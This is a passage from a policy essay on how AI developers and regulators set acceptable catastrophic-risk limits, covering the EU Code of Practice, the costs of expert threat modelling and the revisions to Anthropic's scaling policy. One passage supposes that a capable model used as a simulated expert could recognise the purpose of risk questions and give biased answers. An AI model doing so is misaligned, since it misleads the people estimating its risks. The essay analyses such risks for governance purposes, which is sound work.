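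| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | "unreasonable risk", "materially enabled" |

None of these documents specifies how likely a catastrophe must be before a developer has to act. A model with a 1% yearly chance of causing 60 deaths adds 0.6 expected deaths a year, and one with a 0.01% yearly chance of causing a million adds 100. Both events are large enough to count under California's definition, but whether either risk is "material" is a matter of judgement. The definition also applies to each incident separately, so ten attacks that each killed 40 people would fall below its threshold for deaths, despite killing 400 in total.

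California's SB 53 uses "material" in two ways. A "material risk" has to be large enough to matter, and a model "materially contributes" if it plays a large enough part in the harm. A developer could dispute either. The law also uses "foreseeable", which depends on what a developer should have been able to anticipate, and that is especially difficult to judge for attacks that have never happened. Lawmakers often choose flexible words like these so that courts can apply them to cases nobody thought of. This is sensible for judging a company's conduct after a disaster, but it gives a developer little help in choosing a threshold beforehand. The law requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use and lets them decide where to set them.

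The definition of catastrophe may have little effect on those thresholds. The death toll in OpenAI's newer governance framework is at least 40 times lower than the one in its Preparedness Framework. Yet a model reaches the middle of the governance framework's three biological and chemical tiers if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", the same wording the Preparedness Framework uses for its High threshold. OpenAI describes the tiers as a system that "quantifies model capabilities", but the only figure in them is the year 2021, its baseline for existing tools. OpenAI also says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but the governance framework includes none of these estimates.

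### Risk tiers in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU comes closest to requiring developers to state how much risk they accept. The relevant rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code is voluntary, but regulators presume that a developer following it complies with the EU AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could start enforcing the underlying obligations on 2 August 2026.

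A developer that signs the Code must define tiers for each major risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, though they may also include risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer must also estimate the probability and severity of harm and explain why its tiers keep each risk and the overall risk acceptable. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

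The Commission sets no limit of its own in these provisions. A developer may express its estimate as a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, or write "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". Readers could interpret such wording very differently, as the experiments on verbal probabilities showed.

Developers must also include a safety margin, in case their tests underestimate a model, the model improves later, or users get around the safeguards. A margin is easier to set when the limit is a number. If a company's limit is 1 in 10,000 and it thinks its estimates could be ten times too low, it can act when its estimate reaches 1 in 100,000. If its limit is "moderate", it can act at "low", but nobody can tell whether that margin is large enough.

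CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose their own level of acceptable risk under the Code but must do so in advance. This should stop a company from relaxing its standards when it has a valuable model ready to release. The protection is limited, because companies can update their frameworks if they record what changed and why. For example, Free Press Journal reported that when OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in it. Much of the document dated from 2023. A company may have good reasons to revise an old threshold, but outsiders need to see those reasons. CSET notes that developers have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only in limited circumstances.

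### Company, regulator or public

Ziosi and colleagues point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents in aviation. AI developers mostly decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. At OpenAI, a board committee oversees the leadership's decisions about safeguards.

Companies know the most about their models and can change a policy faster than a legislature can amend a law. Regulators may have intelligence about potential attackers and society's weak points. Both kinds of knowledge help estimate the risk, but neither gives anyone special insight into how many deaths other people should have to tolerate.

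Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set the limit, because most of the potential victims have no say in what a company does. This seems right, since a developer receives the revenue from a release but would bear only part of the harm from an epidemic, so it has reason to prefer a higher limit than the public would. An industry body, which Anderson-Samways and colleagues would also accept, could make the companies' limits consistent but would share their incentive to set them high.

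A regulator would need enough expertise to check companies' estimates and perhaps to make its own. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter wanted the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. Governments may also favour lenient limits to help their own AI companies compete with foreign ones.

The public could take part more directly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission consulted the public when it developed its safety goals, and Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals to put similar questions about AI to panels drawn from different parts of society. Most people would find it hard to choose between a risk of 1 in 1 million and a risk of 1 in 10 million. But a panel could discuss whether one disaster with 100,000 deaths is worse than 100,000 separate deaths, or how much medical progress would justify a given risk. A regulator could turn the answers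 into a limit and leave companies to show they meet it. Even then, an epidemic could kill people in countries that had no part in the decision.

### How benefits should count

Koessler and colleagues think that regulators should allow more risk from activities with greater benefits, but the benefits of AI are hard to measure. Maritime regulators once used airlines' revenue to measure the benefits of aviation, took the ratio of those benefits to aviation deaths, and applied it to shipping. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because a company might earn very little from a scientific discovery that helps millions of people.

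Whether to add safeguards also depends on how much of a model's benefit they would block. Suppose a model adds a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that would kill 100,000 people, or 100 expected deaths a year, and saves 500 lives a year by speeding up medical research. Releasing it seems worthwhile. But if safeguards would remove 90% of the risk and only 2% of the benefit, they would prevent 90 expected deaths a year, while the model would save 10 fewer lives. The model's total benefits therefore don't justify leaving out the safeguards. If the safeguards instead blocked 30% of the benefit, the model would save 150 fewer lives a year, and someone who cared only about the expected number of deaths would release it without them.

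Many people would reject that conclusion. They might think that a catastrophe is worse than the same number of deaths spread over centuries, or that a company has no right to expose people to a danger they haven't agreed to, even if doing so saves more lives elsewhere. Better estimates would not settle either disagreement.

Uncertainty about the numbers is a separate problem. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with such high stakes and so much uncertainty, and mention testing each option against many plausible futures as an alternative. In the example, the expected deaths without safeguards might be anywhere from 1 to 10,000 a year. Safeguards that do 10 lives' worth of harm would then do about nine lives' worth of net harm at the low end and save nearly 9,000 lives at the high end. A cautious developer could choose them without settling on a single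 estimate.

Some safety guidance does not allow benefits to justify a risk above the upper limit. Koessler and colleagues interpret this as a rule for applying a limit, and think that whoever sets the limit should still consider benefits. This distinction is useful for AI because a company that could weigh the benefits again for every release could find a reason to exceed the limit whenever a model was valuable enough.

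### One model or the whole industry

Limiting the risk from each model doesn't limit the total risk. If 12 developers each offered four models, and each model independently added 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, the total would be about 0.48%, or 48 times the limit for one model. To keep the total to 1 in 10,000, a regulator would have to limit each model to about 2 in 1 million.

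US regulators dealt with a simpler version of this problem for rocket launches. They used to set separate limits of 30 in 1 million each for explosive debris, toxic releases and blast waves, then replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in 1 million. The total stayed about the same, but an operator could now accept more of one danger if it reduced another. AI developers still judge each risk separately, with no combined limit. Ziosi and colleagues consider it unclear whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to rule out a model.

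The risks from different companies are harder to combine because they overlap. If the same few attackers would use any of the 48 models, and would do equally well with each, the total might be close to 0.01% (1 in 10,000) rather than 0.48%. A regulator would also have to divide the permitted risk. Giving each model an equal share would reward companies for splitting one product into several, while reserving shares for existing developers would keep out new ones.

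Developers who follow the EU Code have to consider the overall risk from each of their models, but these provisions don't make any of them responsible for the industry's total. The Code also exempts a model from its security commitments if it is less capable than one whose weights are already free to download. This avoids spending money to protect a model that an attacker doesn't need to steal, but one company's release can then lower the security required of others.

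The period a risk limit covers also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month limit would fit companies' yearly planning, but developing a biological weapon may take several years. A one-year estimate would leave out an attack that a model could help cause in the third year after its release. For an open-weight model, which the company can't recall, a limit would have to cover every year in which people might still use it.

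## What the threat modelling costs

A developer that wants to show it is within a risk limit needs an estimate of the risk, and producing one takes money and the time of scarce specialists. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, where participants worried that the field had too few resources to keep up with new risks. The work can also delay a release and take safety staff away from other tasks. Some of it depends on secret information, and a detailed threat model could help an attacker.

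### Specialists' time

The simplest case is estimating a single number. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot on one step of a cyberattack, the creation of working malware. The researchers invited 20 experts to a two-hour online workshop and offered $200 to those who could accept payment. Eleven agreed, but two couldn't attend and two left after an hour, so only seven answered every question. The researchers also had to discard the answers of two experts who had misread the question.

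In the pilot, the experts spent 15 minutes on each of five levels of AI capability. Murray and colleagues later asked each expert in their ransomware study for 50 estimates per round, which would take 12.5 hours at the same pace. But each estimate consisted of four numbers and a written explanation, and there was a second round, so a reasonable guess is 20 hours per expert, or 180 hours for nine experts.

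In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) write that specialists may charge several hundred dollars an hour for this kind of work. At $300 an hour, the ransomware panel would cost $54,000, and panels for all nine of the study's scenarios would cost about $490,000. The researchers convened a human panel for only one scenario. They say the process takes weeks or months of commitment from highly skilled people.

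Righetti's bioterrorism estimate, which covers one narrow threat model, shows how much of the work comes before expert review. Righetti first spent a year on discussions and interviews, for which he thanks more than 30 people. He then paid six specialists $1,000 each and five superforecasters $400 each to review his draft, and advised them to spend about five hours on it, which comes to $8,000 for about 55 hours. He also drew on a separate forecasting survey, and another organisation built the interactive version of his model.

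The specialists in these two studies earned about $100 to $200 an hour, less than Lorenz and Fritz's figure. Some probably took part because they cared about the subject. A developer that needed the same people several times a year couldn't rely on that interest.

### Trials and delays

Laboratory trials use far more hours, though each hour costs less. Active Site's trial offered 153 novices up to 156 hours each, or nearly 24,000 hours in total. At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, paying the participants would cost about $600,000. If the laboratory, materials and staff cost twice that, a trial of this size would cost roughly $2 million.

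Larger trials quickly become unaffordable. The table applies the same wage and hours to the sample sizes calculated earlier and leaves out all other costs.

| Increase in success rate to detect | Participants | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 15% | 274 | $1.1 million |
| 5% to 10% | 862 | $3.4 million |
| 1% to 2.3% | About 3,000 | $12 million |
| 1% to 1.32% | More than 34,000 | More than $130 million |

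The last row corresponds to the most lenient limit borrowed from other industries. A developer could perhaps afford to test for a doubling, but not for an increase as small as the one in that row.

Trials and panels also take time. Active Site's trial took about eight months from start to publication. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a three-round expert study typically takes three to four months. If a developer waited for either before releasing a model, the delay could easily cost more than the research. For a model expected to earn $1 billion a year, each week of waiting would postpone about $19 million of revenue. Users would also have to wait for the benefits.

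Most of this delay is avoidable, because experts can estimate a capability's effects before any model has it. Developers are most likely to be delayed when a model is more capable than any the experts had considered.

### Secrets and published details

Some of the most useful evidence isn't public. Murray and colleagues suggest that later studies of cybercrime could use privileged data from security companies. Intelligence agencies may know about terrorist plots that never reached the news, and that knowledge would help with the least certain parts of Righetti's calculation. A developer can't simply buy this information, since access depends on having partners willing to share it and staff who are allowed to see it.

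Publishing a threat model is risky because attackers can learn which step most often defeats them and work on it, even as defenders learn what to protect. Righetti therefore gives less detail about the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic than about his other estimates, though he offers to share more with some decision-makers. This seems right, but it means that most readers can't check an estimate that relies heavily on private conversations and directly scales the final result.

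Even a very small chance of helping an attacker could outweigh the financial costs. Nobody knows how much publishing the missing details would raise the yearly probability of an epidemic, but suppose the increase were 1 in 1 million. With 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that would add 2.5 expected deaths a year. Righetti values a life at about $8.75 million, so the expected harm would be about $22 million a year.

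Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues favoured publishing the general findings and giving sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies. Some thought that the structure of a risk model was often more useful to share than its exact values, which may be more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. Participants also suggested legal protection for disclosures made in good faith, because a company that reveals a dangerous scenario before it has a remedy might face lawsuits or bad publicity.

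### Staff taken from other safety work

The people best able to model a threat are often those who would otherwise be reducing it. A cybersecurity expert who spends 40 hours on estimates has 40 fewer hours to defend a network, and a company's analysts may come from the teams that build its safeguards.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, warns in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that safety-minded employees do much of the work such policies create, which can divert them from more important tasks. If they think a requirement is unreasonable, they may also try to satisfy its wording rather than its purpose. For example, he worries that concentrating on a few measures to prevent theft of model weights led Anthropic to neglect less glamorous security work.

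His examples are only indirect evidence about threat modelling because most of them concern the cost of safeguards. He had also spent about a year arguing for looser requirements. But one example is directly relevant. More than nine months after Anthropic strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite considerable effort that included a well-resourced randomised trial. A developer can therefore pay for a trial and remain about as uncertain as before.

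Karnofsky also thinks this kind of work gave Anthropic a much better understanding of its biggest weaknesses, because Anthropic had to gather information from across the company to explain why its new safeguards were adequate. Employees who later wanted to change a safeguard had to consider how they would justify the change in the next report.

### What older risk studies cost

Nuclear regulators have paid for this kind of analysis since the 1970s. The US Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400, took about 60 people three years and cost about $4 million, or roughly $25 million in today's money. It analysed two reactors in detail and used them to represent about 100. It broke accidents down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the results. Jackson and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale use of these methods to estimate the chance of catastrophic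 failure in a complex engineered system.

WASH-1400 appeared in 1975. A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and stopped treating the estimate of overall risk as reliable. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a stuck valve and a series of operator errors. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk when regulators were concentrating on large pipe breaks. Its list of weak points was therefore more useful than its estimate of overall risk.

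Later nuclear studies were larger or slower. According to Lorenz and Fritz, the commission's 1990 study of five plants, NUREG-1150, involved several hundred experts, who estimated hundreds of parameters over several years. In 2011, the commission approved a study of all the main sources of radioactive release at one two-reactor site, including the stored spent fuel, and it published the first draft volumes in 2022. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) notes that nuclear analysts can model thousands of scenarios, compared with nine in SaferAI's cyber study.

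The closest precedent in biology was much cheaper. In 2014, the US government paused funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, which might make viruses more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health then paid Gryphon Scientific about $1.1 million to assess the risks and benefits. Gryphon delivered its final report in 2016, after about a year. A federal advisory board used the report in its recommendations, and in 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review process. Gryphon mostly compared the risks of different viruses and experiments, because data on laboratory accidents were too poor for reliable absolute estimates. These comparisons were enough to help officials decide which experiments needed extra review, but not to show that the total risk was below 1 in 10,000.

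Nuclear regulators could also spread their costs across many reactors and over a long period. A cost of $25 million divided among 100 reactors is only $250,000 each. A reactor may run for 40 years or more with much the same design, while an AI developer may replace its best model within months.

### An estimate for one developer

Suppose a developer estimates the risks from cyberattacks, known and new biological or chemical weapons, and the loss of control over its own models. It updates these estimates every three to six months, the interval Anthropic has set for its risk reports. The table gives lean, middle and heavy versions of this work. All the inputs are assumptions, some based on the studies above.

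| | Lean | Middle | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 5 | 20 | 80 |
| Panels per scenario per year | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Experts per panel | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Hours per expert per panel | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Pay per hour | $200 | $300 | $500 |
| **Cost of panels** | $0.1 million | $2.2 million | $57.6 million |
| Full-time analysts, at $300,000 each | 2 | 8 | 40 |
| **Cost of analysts** | $0.6 million | $2.4 million | $12 million |
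| Laboratory trials per year, at $2 million each | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| **Cost of trials** | $0 | $2 million | $8 million |
| **Total per year** | $0.7 million | $6.6 million | $77.6 million |

The lean version has one or two scenarios for each danger. The middle version has SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios and 11 others, and about as many analysts as worked on SaferAI's cyber report. The heavy version has 56 cyber scenarios, assuming that one in ten of SaferAI's combinations is worth modelling, and 24 others. Each expert in the heavy version works 40 hours, equivalent to a month of part-time work.

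So a reasonable guess is several million dollars a year, though a determined developer could spend ten times as much. Updating every three months instead of every six would raise the middle estimate to $8.7 million. The number of scenarios and the frequency of panels affect the total much more than the hourly rate does. The hourly rate rises by two-thirds between the middle and heavy versions, while the cost of panels rises 27-fold.

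The middle estimate leaves out delays, the cost of any harm from leaked details, and the testing that developers already do. It also treats the quantities as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. Ten quantities form 45 pairs, so if experts also had to estimate how closely each pair was related, they would have 55 questions to answer instead of ten, and the panels could cost about $12 million instead of $2.2 million.

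Finding enough experts would probably be harder than paying them. The middle version has 20 panels of nine experts, or 180 seats. Murray and colleagues approached 43 people to fill nine seats, so at that rate a developer would have to approach 860. If each expert sat on four panels, the developer would need only 45 experts and would have to approach about 215 people, but each expert would spend 160 hours a year on the work. Five developers working separately would need five times as many experts, all from a small group of people who understand both AI and the danger in question.

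### Simulated experts and shorter questionnaires

Simulated experts would remove most of this bottleneck, and their estimates can be updated without reassembling a panel. Lorenz and Fritz used language models to repeat a 2019 expert study of how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. When they added measurements published after the original study, one AI panel's central estimates fell by 11% to 28%. In another test, most of the simulated experts misread a question about ransom payments, so the researchers clarified it and ran it again. In the human pilot on malware, the organisers could only discard the answers from people who had misread the question.

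Replacing a human panel with simulated experts would make a developer's estimates less independent and understate their uncertainty. In Lorenz and Fritz's tests on hacking benchmarks, simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time. The choice of language model also affected the answers more than the choice of expert persona did, so five simulated specialists provide less independent judgement than five people would. Jackson and colleagues also point out that the estimates would come from the same kind of system the developer is assessing. A more capable model might recognise the purpose of the questions and give biased answers. Policymakers may also trust a human panel more, even if it is no more accurate.

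As a compromise, human experts could estimate only the quantities on which simulated experts are least reliable. If that were four quantities out of ten, the panels in the middle version would cost about $0.9 million instead of $2.2 million.

Analysts can also ask fewer questions. Murray and colleagues did not ask experts about any step that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time. Since a probability can't exceed 100%, this can hide a relative increase of at most 18% per step. That is small for one step, but three such steps could together hide an increase of up to 63%.

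### Sharing the work

Much of a threat model would be the same at every company. The number of criminals, the defences of a hospital and the death toll of an epidemic don't depend on which developer made the AI model. If five developers each followed the middle version, they would spend about $33 million a year in total. If they shared the panels and half of the analysts' work, they would save about $13 million and need far fewer experts.

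Cybersecurity is the easiest place to start, because analysts already share a catalogue of attackers' goals and methods. Jackson and colleagues found no equivalent for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control, so companies would first have to agree on how to describe those threats.

The disadvantage is that every company would repeat the same mistake. If one shared estimate of the number of attackers were ten times too low, all five developers would underestimate the risk and have no other estimate to check it against. Participants in the workshop therefore wanted several risk models with different assumptions. Two or three independent teams serving the whole industry might be a good compromise. They would cost less than five separate efforts, and comparing their results would still show where the answer depends on a disputed assumption.

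Government institutes could do some of this work and use classified evidence. Workshop participants suggested that governments could collect incident reports, share information and identify new scenarios. This would shift some of the cost to taxpayers rather than reduce it. The work could also be slow, as the nuclear commission's site study shows, and officials may come under pressure to produce reassuring numbers. Jackson and colleagues give the example of the IPCC, whose need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer cautious estimates of climate risk.

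Workshop participants thought that an organisation should not audit a model after helping its developer, so an institute that wrote a company's threat model would be a poor choice to check it. Some preferred developers to produce the basic risk models and outside evaluators to challenge them, which keeps the two roles separate but duplicates some work. Companies may also be reluctant to give information to a regulator. Aviation has dealt with this by having NASA, which is not the regulator, collect safety reports, and participants wanted a similar independent body for AI.

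### Reusing estimates between releases

A developer can reuse parts of its threat model for each new AI model. In Righetti's main scenario, AI changes only people's success in the laboratory and their willingness to try. Estimates of the number of science graduates and the severity of past pandemics will hardly change in six months, so analysts could keep them and concentrate on the two factors that AI changes.

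If the developer in the middle version reconvened panels for only a quarter of its scenarios at each update, it would hold ten panels a year instead of 40. After the first year, panel costs would fall from $2.2 million to about $0.5 million, and the total to $4.9 million. Most of the rest would go to analysts and trials. Developers could save more by using one trial for several similar models.

An old assumption can stop being true without anyone noticing. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the evidence and confidence behind each estimate, so that analysts know what to reconsider when something changes. Participants generally preferred to update a risk model after a new kind of attack, a much more capable AI model or a failed assumption, rather than only on fixed dates. This would avoid repeating work when little has changed. But a company would have to decide whether an event was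 important enough, and might be slow to do so if the decision could delay a release. Also keeping a six-month deadline would limit how long it could wait.

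## Should the numbers come before the thresholds?

AI developers have mostly set capability thresholds first and estimated the risk later, if at all. Standard risk management reverses this order. Under ISO 31000, a general standard used in many industries, an organisation first decides how much risk it will accept, then identifies its risks, estimates them, reduces any that are too high, and monitors for changes. Tests of a model's capabilities belong mainly to the monitoring stage. They can show that a known danger is growing, but not how much of it is acceptable.

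The argument for using the same order with AI has four premises:

1. Only the harm it prevents can justify a threshold.
2. A company can move a line if the terms that define it have no numbers attached.
3. Analysts can produce usable estimates in time.
4. The estimates would improve decisions by more than they cost.

### Thresholds and the harm they prevent

A developer might set a threshold that a model crosses when most people with a life-sciences degree could use it to match specialists at developing a biological weapon. The reason for choosing "most" is not obvious. If only 10% of graduates could do this, that might still be far too many, or it might matter little because hardly any of them would want to build a weapon. The developer can't choose between 10% and 50% without some idea of the harm that would follow from each.

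Koessler and colleagues point out that estimates also put different dangers in the same units. A company that sets its cyber and biological thresholds separately might accept $5 billion a year of expected harm from one and $50 million from the other without noticing. It would probably spend too much of its safety budget on the smaller risk. Starting from harm may reveal dangers that nobody is testing for, such as a model whose moderate skills in hacking and persuasion are dangerous only in combination.

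However, thresholds can be useful even without a calculation behind them. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of these policies, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he wanted them to push companies to prepare safeguards, try out practices that regulators could later require, and build agreement about the risks. Anthropic's researchers, for example, prioritised classifiers that block dangerous exchanges largely because the company's policy called for resistance to jailbreaks. Getting the classifiers to work also required help from product teams, partners that host the models, and staff who dealt with customers' complaints. Karnofsky doubts that so many busy people would have cooperated without a public goal.

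This is a good reason to have thresholds, but it doesn't help a company decide where to set them. Karnofsky himself is unsure whether the work on jailbreaks deserved all the effort it received. To find out, he would need an estimate of the harm it prevented.

### Moving the line or moving the estimate

Koessler and colleagues favour setting the limit before a company has a valuable model to defend. Numbers also make it easier to judge a company afterwards, because if an event it called "unlikely" happens, nobody can tell whether it assessed the risk badly or was unlucky.

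Anthropic's policy, which went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, shows how often a company can change its own requirements. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stronger security standard, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Although the company disclosed the change and the narrower standard may have been more realistic, Anthropic narrowed the requirement just when it had to start complying.

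Companies can revise numbers too. Anthropic's original policy required tests every three months and a safety buffer based on a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the buffer. It then extended the interval to six months and changed the policy to reflect that it couldn't predict the buffer with confidence. The numbers did not prevent these revisions, but they made the shortfalls visible. If the policy had only required tests "regularly", there would have been no specific deadline against which to identify the three-day delay.

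A company that can't move its limit may instead lower its estimate of the risk. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that estimates are subjective enough for a company to get the answer it wants and make it look rigorous, for example by assuming fewer would-be attackers. One remedy they suggest is to have separate assessors estimate each stage of an attack, from the idea to the release of a weapon, so that none of them can steer the total. This would help with a biased assessor, but a company could still choose assessors it knew would give low estimates. Regulators may therefore have to make their own estimates.

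### Estimates that arrive in time

Nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent. In the 1970s, there had been too few serious accidents to calculate a failure rate, so neither the industry nor its critics could be proved wrong. But engineers learned to estimate very small probabilities. They now estimate that the best operating plants have about a 1 in 1 million chance of core damage per year, which is far too low to measure by counting accidents.

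A first attempt to estimate AI risk could be much simpler than a full risk model. An independent body could choose a panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI specialists with no ties to the developer. The panel would estimate the yearly chance that each of several states steals a model's weights, and the chance that stolen weights leak or help someone make a biological weapon. It would also estimate the chance of a catastrophic accident before the developer's next round of tests. It could publish its methods and keep the most sensitive answers private.

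The comparison with nuclear power is imperfect because engineers understand how reactor parts fail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes a similar point about aviation, where regulators can set risk limits because they have data on well-understood failures. There is little historical data on AI, and AI systems may fail in ways nobody has seen.

AI also changes much faster than reactors do. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial but found its results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had since appeared.

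Whether an estimate is usable depends on the decision. The bioterrorism calculation put the threshold between about 0.1 and more than 100 percentage points of uplift. That range is useless for choosing between a threshold of 2 points and one of 3, but it can still justify a safeguard that would be worth having at both ends.

Whether estimates are worth their cost also depends on whether they could change a decision. A year of moderately detailed modelling might cost several million dollars, less than delaying a successful model by a week, so even a small improvement in a large decision could pay for it. But the modelling doesn't improve a decision if every plausible result would lead to the same choice.

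### Karnofsky's grey zone

The people who designed the first safety frameworks expected models to cross a recognisable line. They hoped this would happen early enough to prevent serious harm, but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act. Karnofsky now thinks this was a mistake because of what he calls the "grey zone", where it is no longer possible to show that a risk is low but not yet possible to show that it is high. Anthropic describes a similar "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon.

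Claude Opus 4 was in this zone when Anthropic released it in May 2025. Under the policy then in force, Anthropic could keep its ordinary safeguards only if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The company couldn't establish this for Opus 4, so it applied the stronger safeguards.

Anthropic could act quickly because it had prepared. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its latest model when it started work on the safeguards, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but it expected that models released in the near future might. Besides the classifiers, the safeguards included more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. Model weights are so large that stealing them under this limit would take a long time, which gives the company a better chance of noticing.

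Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, which is critical of the company, noted that Anthropic presented the move as "precautionary and provisional". Nine months later, the evidence was still inconclusive, but Anthropic had kept the safeguards and considered their cost reasonable.

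Judgement worked well here. If Anthropic had waited for a good estimate of the risk, it would have had to release Opus 4 with weaker protection or hold it back for months. But the decision was relatively easy, because the company could tolerate being wrong.

The next thresholds were much harder, because people generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers once models reached them. Karnofsky believes Anthropic could have achieved this in time only by pausing development, possibly for years, or by doing something almost as drastic. Declaring that a model had reached one of these thresholds could therefore have badly damaged the company. He doubts the public would have gained much, since a company that paused while still in the grey zone would probably seem to be raising a false alarm. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's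 models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think this led the company to make any unreasonable decisions. He also worries that heavy requirements take safety staff away from better work and encourage box-ticking.

Events since Anthropic dropped the implied pause give his argument some support. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors it had met its threshold for doubling the rate of AI progress. The company based this on its overall progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

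Anthropic might have been much slower to announce this if doing so had required a pause. But this is only one case, and AI progress may have become too fast for the company to reach any other conclusion.

The grey zone is a stronger argument against requiring proof than against using numbers. If a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model would cause severe harm, the developer can't show that the risk is either low or high. But a 30% chance is more than enough to justify many safeguards. The number may be less useful for persuading other people. Anthropic found that its uncertainty made for a weak case for action by the rest of the industry, and an estimate from its own staff might not have been much more convincing.

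### Flexibility without commitment

Critics of Anthropic's 2026 policy say it leaves the company free to do almost anything. For its most important recommendations, the policy calls for a "strong argument" that the risk is under control. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic will judge the strength of its own arguments, and that a company can always convince itself if the decision matters enough to it. He adds that people who trust Anthropic to do this might not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI. He sees the danger of giving governments a veto they could abuse, but until there is a process people can trust, he wants the requirements to be more concrete.

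A critic in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the old policy as binding. The critic compares this to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages and then changes its privacy policy a week later. The critic sums up the whole approach of promising to act if a model crosses a line by saying, "There are no ifs, there are also no thens." On this view, no clear tests trigger the promises, and no company or country has really bound itself to act. The critic would rather campaign for laws that slow AI development immediately, for example by making companies liable for the harm they cause.

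Karnofsky replies that he always expected these policies to work mainly by influencing regulation, and that they had allowed for exceptions if less careful competitors raced ahead. He also denies that Anthropic can rewrite its policy whenever it likes, pointing out that he began pushing for the new version a year before it came out. He thinks a rigid promise can force a company into the wrong action when circumstances change, and that people should judge each revision on its merits.

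The critics are right that outsiders can't enforce a promise that a company is free to rewrite, and putting a number in the promise doesn't change that. Enforcement requires a regulator, a court or an independent board with the power to refuse.

Companies can also be cautious without a binding commitment. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that when a critic challenged Anthropic's record in October 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei cited its aggressive filtering of biological content and its delay of Claude Mythos. A later decision is clearer evidence. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Six weeks is substantial when the leading US companies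 are often only a few months apart.

In February, Karnofsky had written that he didn't expect any frontier company to slow down significantly and unilaterally because of a policy like this one. The delay suggests that flexible terms leave room for more caution than he expected, though Anthropic may have acted for reasons unrelated to the policy. But nobody outside the company could have counted on the delay or demanded it. Amodei himself wants the law to require risk assessments and to let regulators block models that are too dangerous.

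### Estimates as a guide to capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues think limits on risk are better in principle than limits on capability, but that current risk estimates are too unreliable to base release decisions on. They recommend using the estimates to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds for decisions.

A company would first state how much risk it accepts. It would then model how AI capabilities could lead to harm, even if the model covered only a few important scenarios. It would find the capability level at which the estimated risk exceeds the limit, set its threshold there, and choose safeguards that should bring the risk back down. When a new AI model arrived, staff could test its capabilities and act on the results without estimating the risk again.

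Suppose a company's limit is $1 billion of added harm a year, and its analysts produce these invented estimates:

| Level of capability | Best estimate of added harm per year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | $0.2 billion | $0.02 billion to $2 billion |
| Intermediate | $1.5 billion | $0.1 billion to $15 billion |
| Advanced | $8 billion | $1 billion to $60 billion |

The best estimates suggest a threshold at the intermediate level. A cautious company might choose the basic level, because even there the harm could be twice the limit. The ranges are too wide to settle the choice, but the company would know that waiting for the advanced level would be hard to defend.

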